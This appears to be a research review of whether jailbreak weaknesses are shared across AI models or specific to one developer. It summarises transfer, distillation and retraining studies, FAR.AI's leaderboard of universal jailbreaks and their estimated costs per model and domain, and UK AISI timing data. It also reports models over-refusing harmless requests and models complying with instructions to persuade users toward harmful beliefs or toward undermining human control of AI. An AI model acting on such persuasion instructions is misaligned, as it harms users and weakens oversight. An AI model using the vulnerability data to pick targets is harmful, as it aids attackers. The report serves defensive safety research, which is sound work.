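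A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another when it was stronger on the first model and when the two models were more similar. Its strength on the first model also predicted its success on the second better when the models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer.

Some pairs of models with dissimilar representations also had strong transfer, so similar representations can't be the whole explanation. Prompt difficulty may explain the transfer between these models. If a few strategies work on nearly every model and others on almost none, a prompt's strength on one model will predict its success on any other. Angell and colleagues' measure doesn't separate this effect from similarity between two particular models.

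The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which might mean that representations matter more in large models. But only six of the 20 models are that big, and three of those six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

In 57 of the 190 distinct pairs, both models come from the same family, so they share a developer and probably much of their pretraining text and safety data. Similar representations could therefore be a sign of shared training instead of a separate cause. Angell and colleagues partly answer this objection. In three pairs of models from different families, they made the representations more alike and found that more jailbreaks transferred. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that the failure of safety training to generalize is only part of the explanation. The intervention is better evidence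 of a cause than the correlation is, but it may have changed more about the models than the similarity they measured.

### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. If companies train on text from the same popular models, their own models could inherit the same weaknesses.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) offers some support for the shared-training explanation. Jailbreaks worked on the teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1% of the time, yet the student models became less safe after training on its refusals. The paper attributes this to students magnifying a teacher's small weaknesses, but adds that distillation may also make a student forget some of its earlier safety training. In that case, the student would fail more often, but not necessarily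 on the same prompts as its teacher.

Student models seem to pick up general habits more easily than narrow ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models with a planted habit of refusing whenever a particular trigger appeared. The teachers followed this habit almost perfectly, but students trained on their sampled text inherited little of it. Students trained on the probabilities the teachers assigned to possible next words could inherit much more. Broader traits, such as benchmark performance, passed to students even through seemingly unrelated text.

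Like a jailbreak failure, a planted refusal appears only on certain prompts. A company that trains on a rival's published answers may therefore pick up some of the rival's general caution or permissiveness but few of its specific failures. Even general caution doesn't transfer reliably. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models refused 32.00% of harmless prompts in a test of moral judgement, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models.

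### A general tendency to comply

Helm and colleagues compared models by their answers, without access to their internal representations. Their 82 models came from 24 providers and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 2,622 prompts, and Helm and colleagues embedded every answer. The distance between models A and B over m prompts is

distance = √[(|a₁ − b₁|² + … + |aₘ − bₘ|²) / m],

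where a₁ and b₁ are the embeddings of their answers to the first prompt, and so on. Models that refuse the same prompts in similar words end up close together, as do models that comply in similar words. Helm and colleagues then placed the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, on which the distances match these values as closely as possible.

They also drew a separate map for each of 11 harmful categories. For every pair of categories, they measured how far apart the prompts were in meaning and how much the two maps differed. These two distances had a correlation of 0.649, which means that models that answer alike in one category tend to answer alike in related categories. The correlation doesn't measure how alike the models are, because it compares categories with one another.

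The subject of the prompts mattered much less when Helm and colleagues predicted how often a model would fail. They found each model's five nearest neighbours on a map built from one category of prompts, then used those neighbours' attack success rates (ASRs) to predict the model's ASR in another category. Maps from every category gave better predictions than the average ASR of all models. A map built from harmless prompts did about as well as the map from the median harmful category. Helm and colleagues suggest that the maps capture a "general behavioral posture" more than separate weaknesses on particular subjects.

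The harmless prompts came from a benchmark of adversarial conversations, and GPT-4o labelled them as harmless. Some may still look suspicious enough for a cautious model to refuse, so ordinary questions about cooking, for example, might predict a model's ASR less well. The predictions also cover only how often a model fails, so two models with the same posture and ASR could still fail on different prompts.

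A model's developer was a fairly weak predictor of its ASR. Combining the map with the model's results on only five prompts predicted its ASR better than averaging the ASRs of the same company's other models. With 50 prompts, this combination also identified the most vulnerable quarter of the models well, scoring 0.94 on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect method scores 1.

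Helm and colleagues also clustered the 82 models, and the groups didn't match the companies. One group held 67 models and spanned most providers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a group of three with models from Inflection and Z.ai, while Anthropic's other four models were outside it. The boundaries between groups were weak, with a silhouette score of 0.250, so the exact groups don't mean much, but most companies' models answered in similar ways.

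Posture can also change without new training. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions a business writes for its assistant. The model's ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Two products built on the same model could therefore have very different ASRs, and two companies' models could have similar ASRs partly because of their system prompts.

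Prompt difficulty alone explains a good deal of why models fail on the same prompts. With results from at least ten prompts, the Rasch model of prompt difficulty predicted attack success rates better than the map alone. The map helped most with five or fewer prompts.

### Repeating the same training

If shared training determines which prompts break a model, repeating the training should reproduce the failures. Chang and colleagues published a test of this in October 2026. They started with one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of base models, covering 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text and its creators' choices about how to filter and mix it.

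For each recipe, DataDecide has three base models, pretrained separately on the same text with different random seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. Each model's failure profile covers 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The table compares three kinds of model pair. The correlations in the first row are corrected for noise from the limited number of answers.

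| Measure | Same pretraining run | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between failure profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first model's | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
| Correlation between rankings of the 91 attack templates | 0.980 | 0.741 | 0.713 |

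A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, for one recipe only, and the correlation was again much lower for pairs from different runs than for pairs from the same run.

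If each model's failure profile is a sum of independent parts, some of them shared with other models, the correlation between two models is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the parts they share. On that assumption, these correlations imply that about 78% of the variation is common to all 150 models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the individual pretraining run and 2% from the order of the safety examples.

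So models share most of the profile, even when they learned from different text. The prompts that reliably break a model, those that get through at least nine times in ten, support this. They make up about 22% of the prompts for a typical model, so if two models failed independently, about 22% of the prompts that reliably break one would also reliably break the other. For models trained on different data, the figure is 58.7%, about 2.7 times as high. Even two models from the same run reach only 75.0%, partly because a small change can push a prompt below the nine-in-ten line.

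For pairs of models trained on different data, only 0.4% of prompts got through at least nine times in ten on one model and at most one time in ten on the other. However, only 0.4% of prompts reliably got through on all 150 models, although many are harder than average for most models to handle safely.

The data recipe might matter more if the recipes differed more. Most of the 25 recipes are variations on a few public collections of web text. The recipe that stood out kept only the 3% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest, and its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from the other recipes. Models from two companies with very different private data might also have a correlation below 0.779.

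The recipe also had a larger effect on how often models failed than on which prompts they failed on. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. These estimates are very uncertain, and with a different judge the pretraining run accounted for more than the recipe did.

### What belongs to a single run

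Some of the overlap in failures comes from the strength of certain templates and the difficulty of certain requests. When Chang and colleagues subtracted both effects, the difference in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining correlations were 0.946 for the same run, 0.421 for a new run on the same data, and 0.365 for different data.

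Models from different runs are therefore similar in which templates work best against them and which requests they most often fail to refuse. They are much less similar in which combinations of template and request succeed. Models trained on different data still share some of these combinations (correlation 0.365), so the average difficulty of each template and each request doesn't capture everything they have in common.

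The rest of the profile is specific enough to identify which run a model came from. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took the failure profile of one model and looked for the closest match among the 75 models that had received their safety examples in the other order. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts.

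They also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. The repeats used the same text, starting values and data order, and differed from the original run only in hardware, software and the tiny variations that occur when graphics processors calculate in parallel. Their models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original run's models and with each other. That is much closer to the 0.814 between runs with different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 between models from the same run. Sharing only the starting values, or only the order of the data, had no detectable effect.

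If even an exact repeat of the training doesn't reproduce these failures, two companies are very unlikely to arrive at them by using the same data and methods. They would need to start from the same base model. In Helm and colleagues' set, for example, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B both build on Meta's Llama, as their names indicate. The failures of such models may not be independent, even though different companies released them.

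In another experiment, Chang and colleagues measured a signal associated with refusal inside each model, which gives one number per prompt. They then replaced one model's numbers with those of a model from another run. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation of two models from separate runs and that of two models from the same run. Runs therefore differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers this signal. The share of the gap closed ranged from about 40% to 62% across individual pairs, and the experiment used a single data recipe.

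### Changing the safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so the 78% common to all of them could come from the prompts, those examples or both. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues report a smaller experiment that helps separate these causes. They took the three base models from one recipe and replaced all 110,800 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections. The replacements contained just as many refusals of harmful prompts, and the other 755,338 examples and the later preference training stayed the same.

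The prompts came from the WildJailbreak collection, which also supplied 49,965 of the original safety examples, and from the set of known templates in HarmBench. The table gives the average correlations for this recipe.

| Pretraining run | Safety data | All 3,212 prompts | 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts | 1,212 HarmBench template prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
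| Different | Same | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same | Different | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different | Different | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Replacing the safety examples, which make up about 13% of the fine-tuning data, changed the failure profiles far more than a new pretraining run did. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that models from the same pretraining run would still have a correlation above 0.811 after the change. They therefore limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same safety training.

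Nearly all of the drop comes from the WildJailbreak prompts. When both the run and the safety data differed, the correlation was 0.339 on those prompts but 0.684 on the HarmBench templates. This is probably because the original models had trained on thousands of examples similar to the WildJailbreak test prompts, and the new models hadn't. The safety examples seem to have largely determined which prompts of that kind the models failed on.

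This supports the idea that shared safety data produces shared failures, but only for prompts that resemble the data. On the HarmBench templates, changing the safety data between two separate runs lowered the correlation only from 0.773 to 0.684, so most of the similarity there must come from something else. The obvious candidates are prompt difficulty and the pretraining text and preference training that the models still shared.

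The experiment doesn't directly test whether different safety datasets leave out the same cases, since Chang and colleagues replaced whole datasets instead of removing one kind of request from them. A more direct test would be to remove the same kind of request from two otherwise different safety datasets, train models on each, and check whether both groups failed on that kind of request.

The new safety data also cut the average failure rate, as scored by the judge, from 0.49 to 0.25, although Chang and colleagues had expected it to rise. Safety data can change both how often models fail and where they fail, even when the data contains the same number of refusals of harmful prompts.

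### How close this comes to two companies

Of these results, the correlation of 0.470 comes closest to comparing two companies' models, because both the pretraining run and most of the safety training differ. But it comes from three base models, one recipe and one alternative set of safety data. The models also share the same size, design, pretraining text and final stage of training, all of which may differ between companies.

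Chang and colleagues also compared their 150 models with OLMo 2 1B, from the research institute Ai2. It is about the same size and went through nearly the same safety training, but its pretraining was different. Its failure profile had an average correlation of 0.636 with theirs, well below the 0.779 between models from different recipes. Pretraining can therefore matter more than the comparison of recipes suggests.

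Model size also seems to matter. On the main recipe, the correlation with OLMo 2 was 0.672 for models with one billion parameters, 0.438 for 300 million and 0.318 for 150 million. Chang and colleagues give no margins of error, and the smallest models failed on most prompts, which leaves less variation to compare. Still, the decline suggests that a company's small and large models may have quite different patterns of failure, even with the same safety training.

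These results don't show how similarly the leading companies' models fail. Those models are far larger than one billion parameters, and they differ in pretraining text, safety data and training methods all at once, which could make their failures less alike than those of Chang and colleagues' models. Their failures could also be more alike if large models represent text in increasingly similar ways, as Angell and colleagues' results tentatively suggest. Researchers could measure the similarity without access to anyone's training data. They could give a company's model each of the 1,212 template prompts 20 times, for a total of 24,240 answers, and compare the resulting profile with that of a rival's model. The comparison could show how much the two have in common beyond what the strength of the templates and the difficulty of the requests explain.

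## Why do some weaknesses belong to one model or one company?

Attacks that never work on one company's model can work hundreds of times on another's. Chance differences between pretraining runs, which Chang and colleagues measured, affect which prompts get through but are unlikely to produce gaps that large. The strongest evidence that developers differ comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard. Its results by subject suggest that one reason is that companies protect some subjects much more heavily than others.

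### Four models and the same 1,500 attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that FAR.AI ran with 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A program combined known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

The test had three rounds because trying every attack on every request would have cost too much. An attack passed the first round in a domain if it worked on at least 4 of 8 requests, and the second if it worked on at least 12 of 24. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests.

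| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any model, but 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Even the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks.

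Company policy probably doesn't explain the gap. Timm and colleagues asked each model to label all 360 requests as harmful or harmless. Three of the models labelled every request harmful or blocked the question, and Grok 4.5 did so for 359. The models also rarely gave harmful answers to the plain requests, and large differences appeared only under attack. In ten tries at each plain request, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

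Errors by the automated judge are also an unlikely explanation. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. But the sample included 200 answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among them.

But a score of zero covers only the attacks in the test. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack after each refusal, though they say these methods can work especially well against the most robust models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, likewise presents the test as a minimum that any model should pass.

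### What the $58 buys

FAR.AI also reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its simplest measure is the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures imply total spending of roughly $3,650 and $5,000, respectively.

The technical report for FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of those from the random search worked in only one domain. None was universal in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested".

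Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find a single jailbreak in a chosen domain:

expected cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Attacks that pass are tested on the other 95 of the 103 requests. If 5% of attacks pass, the average attack takes 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 queries, instead of 103. The correction raises the query count when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because ten versions of the same trick are harder to find by chance than ten separate tricks.

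If no attack worked, the researchers calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, a random search of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues therefore treat 3 in 1,000 as the highest plausible rate, which gives a cost of at least $14,200. This bound reflects the size of the search and is the same for every model and domain where the search found no universal jailbreak, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

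The measured gap depends on the attacker's method. With the quick first check, a universal jailbreak for Grok's cheapest domain costs $102, less than a hundredth of the $14,200 lower bound for the two stronger models. Running the full test on every attack would raise that cost to $719. With the full test, a universal jailbreak for Gemini's cyber domain would cost $6,200, a little under half of the bound. The true gap may be much larger, since nobody knows how far the costs for the two stronger models exceed the bound. The ranking stayed the same under every set of assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

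### All four models held in biology

The gap between the companies disappears in biology, where no attack was universal on any of the four models. The table compares the estimated costs with the share of plain requests that each company's system blocked before the model began to answer.

| Domain | Cost, Grok 4.5 | Cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, Grok 4.5 | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, Claude Fable 5 |
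|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | None found | None found | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

Biology is the only domain in which all four systems blocked most plain requests. Google and xAI can evidently protect a domain well, so their models' weaknesses in the other four domains look more like a result of priorities than of a general inability to resist jailbreaks.

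Blocking plain requests is only part of the explanation, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked few of them outside biology and cyber, yet the model had no universal jailbreaks in any domain, so other protections must have worked. Grok's system blocked 39% of the chemical requests, but chemical was its easiest domain to break.

The judge may also make biology look better protected than it is. It missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks in the human check, more than in any other domain. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% and fall short of the 75% needed. These misses can't be the full explanation, because the judge found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. It also missed 27% of the successful explosives jailbreaks but still found universal ones on two models.

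Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the ten biology jailbreaks disappeared, while the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A reader who looked only at biology would therefore overestimate how much xAI had improved its model.

### Hours for one subject, minutes for another

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures resistance by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025 and doesn't name the systems it compares. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, gave some of these times in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025).

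| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other harmful content compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |

In these examples, jailbreak times varied more between subjects within a single model than between companies. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and each figure comes from very few attempts. The times also depend on luck and earlier knowledge. One of the ten-minute jailbreaks used a publicly known attack, whereas the experts had to develop a new attack for the seven-hour one.

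The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the best defended. This is consistent with FAR.AI's zeros because the institute's experts spent hours developing attacks against particular systems, while FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks. The institute's figures also predate Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

More capable models resisted attacks only slightly better than less capable ones in a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI. To test whether more capable models are better at recognizing harmful requests, the institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on the model succeeded. R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance.

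The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. The low R² doesn't establish this by itself, since the other 90% of the variation could have many causes, and the institute publishes no figures for what companies spend. But its researchers have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their safeguards, so the conclusion is also based on seeing these defences develop up close.

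The history of the two strongest models on the leaderboard fits this explanation. Anthropic deployed new filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. FAR.AI still found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5 and helped the companies address them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The companies' later success probably owes more to repeated repairs than to any original advantage. They may also have already defended against attacks like those in FAR.AI's test, partly because of FAR.AI's earlier help.

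### How protecting one subject changes the themes

A company can add a filter for one subject without changing the underlying model. Suppose two companies offer the same model, which gives harmful answers to 40% of disguised requests about biology and 40% of those about hacking. One company adds a filter that stops 95% of the harmful biology answers, and the other does the same for hacking. The first product then fails on 2% of biology requests and 40% of hacking requests, and the second does the reverse. A test of the two products would show opposite weaknesses, even though the underlying model is equally weak on both subjects.

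Companies have reasons to start their safeguards with biology. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to protect without blocking legitimate work. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, so a company that blocks every suspicious question about software flaws will also block some useful answers.

Anthropic gave up a lot to make Fable 5 harder to jailbreak. In the month before the model's release in June 2026, the company doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the filters to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier release. The Batch reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because of these filters. Another company could reasonably choose to interrupt its customers less, and its model would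 then be easier to jailbreak on the same subject.

Older scores for a wider range of companies show that the gap between companies depends on the subject. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists eight models' scores on a Stanford University benchmark, where 1 is the safest possible score.

| Model | System and operational risks | Content safety | Societal risks | Legal and rights-related risks |
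|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The best and worst models are 0.70 apart on system and operational risks but only 0.37 apart on content safety. Seven of the eight models have their lowest score on system and operational risks, despite very different overall scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 has its highest score there, which shows that a model can do well in that category. We can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI worked harder on it or had stricter rules for it.

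Easy tests can hide such differences. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), six models scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on the SimpleSafetyTests benchmark but between 0.40 and 0.98 on HarmBench.

### Persuasion on extreme topics

One of the starkest differences between companies appeared without a jailbreak. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether models would try to talk somebody into a harmful belief or act. The system prompt told the model to persuade a user of a given statement, and the user's first message gave an opinion on it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to persuade the user, but not whether anyone would have been convinced.

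Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on clearly harmful topics such as mass murder and human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied less than 10% of the time on these topics. Gemini's rate fell to 75% when Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, one presenting the exchange as research and the other urging the model to try hard.

The three models received the same undisguised requests, and two of them nearly always refused, so the requests weren't especially hard to refuse. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with only 35% of them. If the whole industry had shared this weakness in early 2026, it should have shown up in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, so the failure on these topics was specific to Google's model.

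The weakness had been much more common six months earlier. In the August 2025 version of the test, even the most cautious model shown tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. The weakness then became specific to Google because OpenAI and Anthropic brought their rates close to zero, while Google's rose.

Even "Google's weakness" is too broad a description. Compliance rates varied widely between successive releases of Gemini Pro, with no overall improvement, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied much less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The reasoning setting also mattered for Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to persuade on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning. The other two models stayed near 0% on both settings. Conley and Chang also found a lower failure rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on. A description of a company's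 weakness should therefore name the model, the release date and the setting.

The companies' models differed much less on other topics in the same test. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, so all three models usually complied. This pattern looks like a shared theme, although developers may see some of these requests as legitimate debate.

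### The dispute over Fable 5

The US government's action against Fable 5 in June 2026 treated a jailbreak as a problem with one company's model. Anthropic disagreed in its first statement, describing the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, offered the same level of capability and that security professionals used that capability every day.

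Anthropic later reported that "many less capable models" could find the same software flaws, naming its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Five of the eight other models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's, so the comparison with other companies is based on only three models.

These results concern what the models can do, and models can have the same capability without being vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't claim that the Amazon researchers' technique got past another company's safeguards.

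Anthropic says the wide safety margin that made Fable 5 hard to misuse also made this failure possible. According to the company, the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which the filters block as a precaution. With narrower filters, the same answer would have been allowed and would not have counted as a jailbreak. Comparing counts of reported jailbreaks can therefore make the company with the strictest rules look the least safe.

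Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is the company's own summary. FAR.AI ran a more independent test of Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after the new filter was in place, and found no universal jailbreak in cyber. But a technique that worked on only a few kinds of request wouldn't have counted as universal, so Fable 5 could still have had narrow weaknesses.

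## Does a fix for a shared weakness work in other models?

Anthropic's new filter fixed one jailbreak in one company's product. If several companies' models fail for the same reason, a fix developed on one of them should protect the others. Trying the fix on other models is a more demanding test for a shared weakness than counting shared failures, because researchers change something and see what happens.

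The test can also mislead, because an instruction to refuse everything would protect every model, whatever had caused its failures. A fix that works in other models is good evidence of a shared cause only if those models still answer harmless prompts. The evidence is stronger if a fix from a similar model works better than one picked at random.

### Borrowing a refusal from another model

Helm and colleagues ran such a test on the 82 models they had mapped by the similarity of their answers. Their defense puts a single example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, in front of every prompt. They collected 220 such examples from five models that rarely failed.

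For each of 23 source models, they tested all 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the one that lowered the attack success rate (ASR) most. They then tested the chosen examples on other models with 550 attacks and analysed the results for 51 of these targets. For each target, they compared three ways to choose the source model: at random, from the same provider, or the nearest one on the map.

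Thirty targets had a source model from the same provider. With a keyword judge, borrowing a fix from the same provider cut their attack success rate by 28.6 percentage points on average, and borrowing from the nearest model cut it by 32.7, a gap of 4.1 points (p = 0.004). With a language model as the judge, the gap was only 0.9 points (p = 0.04).

The 4.1-point gain also depends on the map. Helm and colleagues compared seven ways to measure which model is nearest, and the gain under the keyword judge ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 points. They chose among them fairly: for each target, they used the measure that had worked best on the other targets. But the eight-dimensional map they used for most of their other results gives a gain of 2.0 points under the keyword judge and 0.7 under the other judge, and either could be due to chance.

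Under the keyword judge, an example from the same provider's model did no better than one from a random source model or random examples not selected for any model. Knowing which company made a model therefore does little to predict which fix will work on it.

Choosing from three source models worked nearly as well as choosing from all 23. On the 15 targets that had received every source model's example, using the example from the nearest of the 23 cut the ASR by 27.6 points under the keyword judge and 15.0 under the language-model judge. With only three source models, the cuts were 25.8 and 14.9 points. The best single example, used on all 15 targets, did as well as choosing from all 23 (28.2 and 15.0 points), although Helm and colleagues identified it only after seeing the results. They conclude that the quality of the example matters more than the choice of source model.

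The experiment can't directly show how much protection a defense loses when it moves to another model, because Helm and colleagues selected examples only for the 23 source models and excluded them from the targets. No target had an example of its own for comparison. But protection did fall as distance on the map increased. When they grouped the pairs of models into ten bands by distance, the rank correlation between distance and protection was −0.88 under one judge and −0.82 under the other. Averaging within bands hides differences between pairs, so distance probably predicts protection less well for individual pairs.

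The defense also made the source models answer far fewer harmless prompts. With their own chosen examples, they answered 41% of a set of these prompts, down from 73%, according to the keyword judge, and 47%, down from 68%, according to the language model judge. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so everyday questions might suffer less. But on new attacks, the models' harmful answers fell by only about as much as their harmless ones. The example seems to have made the models more cautious in general without making them much better at recognizing harm. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models share a general tendency to comply, but not that they all lack the same piece of safety training.

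### What a defense in the prompt can show

An example in the prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. When the same example works on many models, it shows that they react to the same text in similar ways, and it may give developers an easy temporary fix. It doesn't show why the models failed without it. Even a base model with no safety training might copy a refusal in its prompt, because pretraining teaches models to continue patterns.

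In their second experiment, Helm and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with its 100 system prompts. Borrowed examples beat random ones on 91% of the targets, and the procedure chose the same example for ten of the 21 source configurations. All 100 configurations had identical training, yet their attack success rates differed widely. A defense in the prompt may therefore be correcting the effects of another part of the prompt rather than a gap in training. Researchers have to change the training to test for such a gap.

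### The same safety data in different models

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained three base models on the same safety data, using two sizes of Meta's LLaMA and one of the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon. They mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. A few hundred were enough to make the models substantially safer, and the results were very similar for all three.

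So the same fix can work in models with different pretraining. But these models had no deliberate safety training before the fix, so they all shared an obvious weakness. Today's commercial models fail despite extensive safety training, and their remaining weaknesses may differ more. Bianchi and colleagues also found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless questions that looked dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

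### Training on grouped jailbreaks

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) was an early attempt to turn groups of jailbreaks into training data. The researchers gathered about 16,850 harmful prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 separated each request from the tactics around it and wrote definitions of new tactics. The researchers then clustered the definitions, reducing about 105,000 tactics to 5,688 groups.

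They then had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and paired each new prompt with a refusal. These pairs make up much of WildJailbreak, where Chang and colleagues later got many of their safety examples. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts, some written to look like jailbreaks.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained several versions of Llama 2 7B on the same general data and different parts of WildJailbreak. The first three columns of results give the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with. The last column gives the percentage of harmless prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model refused.

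| Safety examples added | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Templates from another collection | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Plain and disguised, harmful and harmless | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

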